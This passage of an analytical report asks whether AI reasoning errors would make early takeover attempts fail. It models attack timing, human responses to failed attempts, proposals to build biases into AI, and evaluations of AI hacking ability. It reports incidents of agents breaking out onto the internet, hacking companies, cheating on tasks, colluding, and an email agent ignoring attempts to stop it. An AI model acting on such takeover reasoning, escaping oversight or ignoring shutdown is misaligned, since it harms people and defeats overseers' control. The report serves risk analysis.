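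That argument depends on AIs judging their own chances well, and language models often get this kind of judgement wrong. Jev was about 95% confident in its wrong answers to the edited conjunction problem, and the models Epoch AI tested preferred their own work to better work by people. An AI also can't test a forecast about a takeover by attempting one and then starting again. But it could rehearse parts of the plan. For example, it could learn a good deal about whether it could break into a real network by breaking into a practice one.

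An AI that knows its estimates are unreliable could wait longer before attacking. With 1,000 independent estimates, each AI would have to wait about six and a half years longer to delay the first attack to 10 years on average. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.9, two years would be enough. titotal accepts that some AIs would be this cautious but doubts that all of them would. If 990 of the 1,000 held back indefinitely, the first attack by the other ten would still come at 6.9 years on average, assuming independent errors.

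Some AIs might have a reason to attack even if they would probably fail. titotal gives the example of an AI that values success so highly that it would accept a one-in-a-million chance, though titotal doubts such fanatics will exist. A weak AI that expects a better one to replace it soon might also attack early out of desperation.

Fast progress is a more serious difficulty, because if an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, weaker AIs may have no time to try and fail. titotal thinks such a sudden jump is very unlikely and simulated more gradual progress, with companies releasing new AIs over five years. The preparation needed falls from 10 years for the first AI to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 simulations, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that underestimated the preparation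 it needed by 7.6 years.

In another version, the releases are spread over 50 years and the first AIs need 100 years of preparation, which they estimate with a standard deviation of 10 years. The AIs win in this version because the best ones appear around year 50, need only one more year and estimate it accurately. One of the first AIs would have to underestimate by about 49 years, nearly five standard deviations, to attack before them. When titotal cut the initial requirement to 70 years, an underestimate of 19 years was enough, and the first attack was premature again.

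titotal concludes that AIs win when their abilities improve quickly and the early ones make only small errors. The first condition looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2024, given how fast the length of task that agents can finish is growing. The second remains doubtful.

AIs might also agree to hold back, and to restrain any that are too hasty. titotal can't rule this out but thinks such a conspiracy would be fragile and easy to expose. However, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), groups of AI agents already worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote a book of the same name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral observers.

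### An AI with no consistent goal

All of these models start with AIs that seek control, but errors might also keep an AI from seeking it at all. The standard argument for AI takeover says that an AI that always picks whatever best serves its goal will try to gain resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that no physical system can always make the best choice, because finding it takes too much computation.

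Grace describes a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to keep houses tidy, let alone trying to control the world. Correcting its own inconsistencies would not necessarily make a system more single-minded either. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices something odd about oranges and pears and decides to rate them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

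This is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI will seek power, but it doesn't show that an AI must be nearly error-free to be dangerous. People can't compute the best choice either, and some have still seized control of countries. Grace acknowledges that people already pursue goals consistently enough to be alarming.

### When people ignore the warning

Failed attempts protect people only if someone notices them and responds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads people to stop the AI with probability d. If the AI keeps trying until it succeeds or they stop it, its overall chance of success is

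$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

| Chance that a failure gets the AI stopped | Each attempt works 1% of the time | Each attempt works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |

An AI that fails at 99 attempts out of 100 still has an even chance of eventually succeeding if people let it continue after almost every failure. This simple model leaves out learning, which could help either the AI or the people.

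titotal expects people to react strongly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed the growth of nuclear power. A single clumsy attack might make people complacent, titotal concedes, but a series of increasingly serious ones would not.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is much less hopeful. It criticises most takeover stories for pitting a brilliant AI against a fairly competent civilisation. In one of its own scenarios, AIs only slightly more capable than people develop a dangerous virus with human helpers. The work is slow and partly public, and some people raise the alarm, but those with the authority to act are busy or believe that the danger is exaggerated. In other scenarios, a government orders a company to turn off its safety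 filters, and a company skips a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs.

The post's evidence is a list of embarrassing incidents. At OpenAI, a programming mistake flipped the sign of the reward in a model's training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the training pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. In another incident, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it until she ran to her computer. These incidents show that experts make basic mistakes, but they give little idea of how likely a disaster is, because they were chosen for being embarrassing and people caught both problems.

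The incidents of 2026 are a better test of how people respond. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents at OpenAI began to break out onto the internet in May and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incidents had been worse than that account suggested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and several industry leaders were calling for slower AI development. The warnings did change what companies did, but only after agents had been acting outside their limits for months. None of the incidents was an attempt to take over the world, and people might react faster to such an attempt.

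### Harm without a successful plan

Human history gives little reason to think that bad reasoning prevents serious harm. In 1941 Germany's leaders invaded the Soviet Union, believing they would win within months. They had badly misjudged their opponent and lost the war, but around 27 million Soviet citizens died in it. titotal makes the same point about would-be conquerors in general and urges even those who think an AI takeover is impossible to worry about failed attempts.

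An AI with good intentions could also cause a disaster by mistake. titotal imagines one that has to move a deadly strain of smallpox between laboratories. It misreads the package as "smell testing" and sends it to a food science laboratory, where the staff catch the disease. This kind of harm requires very little intelligence. In titotal's most extreme example, a programmable calculator could kill billions of people if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

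More capable AIs will make fewer mistakes on any given task, but people will also trust them with more tasks and more important ones. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 10,000 mistakes. Its successor gets 0.1% wrong, so people let it make 100 million decisions a year, and it makes 100,000 mistakes. If those decisions also matter more, the total harm grows faster than the number of mistakes.

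Rare lapses could matter a great deal for the same reason. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that today's AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. Even if that stayed true, RohanS believes misaligned AI would have a more than 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe because of the few remaining cases. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed. He expects most of the risk to come from AIs that consistently have the wrong goals, although he thinks rare lapses make such an outcome more likely. These are personal estimates, and neither writer offered much evidence for them.

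There is a limit to how bad such failures are likely to be. One reader of the low-competence post replied that a disaster that kills everyone seems much less likely if AIs can't improve themselves rapidly. AI development depends on many things working, including chip factories. In the reader's example, AIs become good at hacking but stay bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams and sabotaged software until it is almost unusable, and AI research stops. That would be catastrophic for many people, but it would also stop the AIs from getting more dangerous.

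### Building human limits into an AI

If errors offer some protection, developers could add them on purpose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed this in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) They suggested limiting an AI's hardware and giving it some human biases to keep it no more capable than an average person.

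On the hardware side, they would give the AI very little working memory, enough to refer to only two or three items at once. They would make it retrieve stored information more slowly than people do. They would also slow its decisions according to Hick's law, a finding from psychology that people take longer to choose when they face more possibilities:

$$\text{decision time} = a + b\,H$$

H is the Shannon entropy of the options, and a and b are constants. When the options are equally likely, H goes up by one each time their number doubles, so choosing among eight takes 2b longer than choosing between two.

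Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because that is nearly enough for a compressed copy of the English Wikipedia. But Qwen3-8B, the small model from the ledger experiment, would take up only about 4 gigabytes at half a byte for each of its 8 billion parameters. The limit would exclude much larger models, but a developer could still fit a lot of knowledge within it.

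For the software, they list 14 biases and the benefits they expect from each. Five of the biases appear below, with this report's own objections.

| Bias | Intended effect | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy (underestimating how long plans take) | The AI can't plan a successful takeover | It may try one sooner |
| Omission bias | Harmful actions look worse than doing nothing | It may do nothing in an emergency |
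| Confirmation bias | It keeps finding reasons to help people | It defends a harmful belief just as stubbornly |
| Authority bias | It adopts conventional values | It may obey anyone who sounds official |
| Spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice) | It behaves well even when nobody is watching | If it has something to hide, it may hide it better |

The planning fallacy is the most doubtful error to rely on for safety. In titotal's model, an extra two years of optimism would bring the average first attack forward from 3.5 years to 1.5. Earlier attacks would help if every failed attack were harmless and led people to act, but otherwise the optimism would just mean more attacks.

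Nobody knows how to install a bias precisely, either. Huang and colleagues' attempts to steer models away from biases worked barely better than random changes, and Weerasekara and colleagues found that the size of a bias depended on the conversation before the question. A safety measure that varies with the prompt would be hard to rely on. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves advise caution because some of these biases lead to irrational behaviour.

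An AI could overcome most of its memory limit by taking notes, as a person does by using paper for long division. A computer with a tiny working memory and a large file to write in would be slower but would reach the same answer.

An AI could use tools to get around other limits. A calculator makes up for weak arithmetic, and a record of how long past projects took can correct an optimistic schedule. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that an AI with internet access could also rent a faster computer, so they would forbid it to modify itself and would encrypt its code. Ordinary fraudsters talk people into things every day, which weakens their argument that the AI couldn't talk people into removing these restrictions because it would be no more intelligent than a person.

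Copies would weaken the limit on speed. If a thousand copies each think at human speed and can divide the work, they can do a thousand years of thinking in a year. titotal makes a similar point with "Bob-em", an imaginary digital copy of a foolish bricklayer, which could transform the economy just because people could copy it so many times.

Running many copies of an AI would make up for limits on speed or memory more easily than for a built-in bias. Every copy would have the same bias, so combining their answers wouldn't remove it. An outside check could still catch the error. For example, if an AI wrongly expects an attack on a computer system to work, it will find out when the attack fails.

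The simplest measures in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal may be the most useful, and they don't require the AI to reason badly. An AI that acts at human speed gives the people watching it time to intervene, and the proposal also calls for a clear log of its activity that it can't erase.

They admit that an AI might not be able to function under all these restrictions, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence this way. They also assume that the first AGI will imitate the structure of the human brain, but the most capable general systems of 2026 are language models. A developer who skipped the restrictions would have a faster, more useful product, so the plan would probably need a law to enforce it.

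### How much protection remains?

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap for now protects people from a sudden takeover. He doesn't expect the gap to last. He worries more about what comes afterwards, as companies rebuild human work around AI to make the AI reliable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Part of its case was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but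 mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's own report. Their conclusion gives some support to the idea that limited ability keeps people safe. It is weaker evidence about reasoning errors in particular, since a model can lack a capability for other reasons, such as missing knowledge.

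This kind of protection also runs out as models improve. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted a low-risk assessment, again partly because of what the models couldn't do. A year later, in November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

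Computer hacking shows how quickly such a change can happen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

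By December, two models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

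These times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. That rating covers models that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

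An agent that has to repair its tools and test its hypotheses still makes mistakes, but they no longer stop it on this task. In hacking, as in programming, a failed attempt usually produces an error message that the agent can use to correct its mistake.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also told them to attack, so their success shows that they can do so when asked, but not whether they would choose to. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate above 78% on this network, but are much weaker evidence about other networks.

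Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the test, so a failed attempt carried no risk of discovery, and d was zero in the formula for repeated attempts. Under that condition, an attacker with any chance of success will get in if it has enough time. An attacker's mistakes would protect a company much more if alert security staff were watching its network, because each mistake could give the intruder away.
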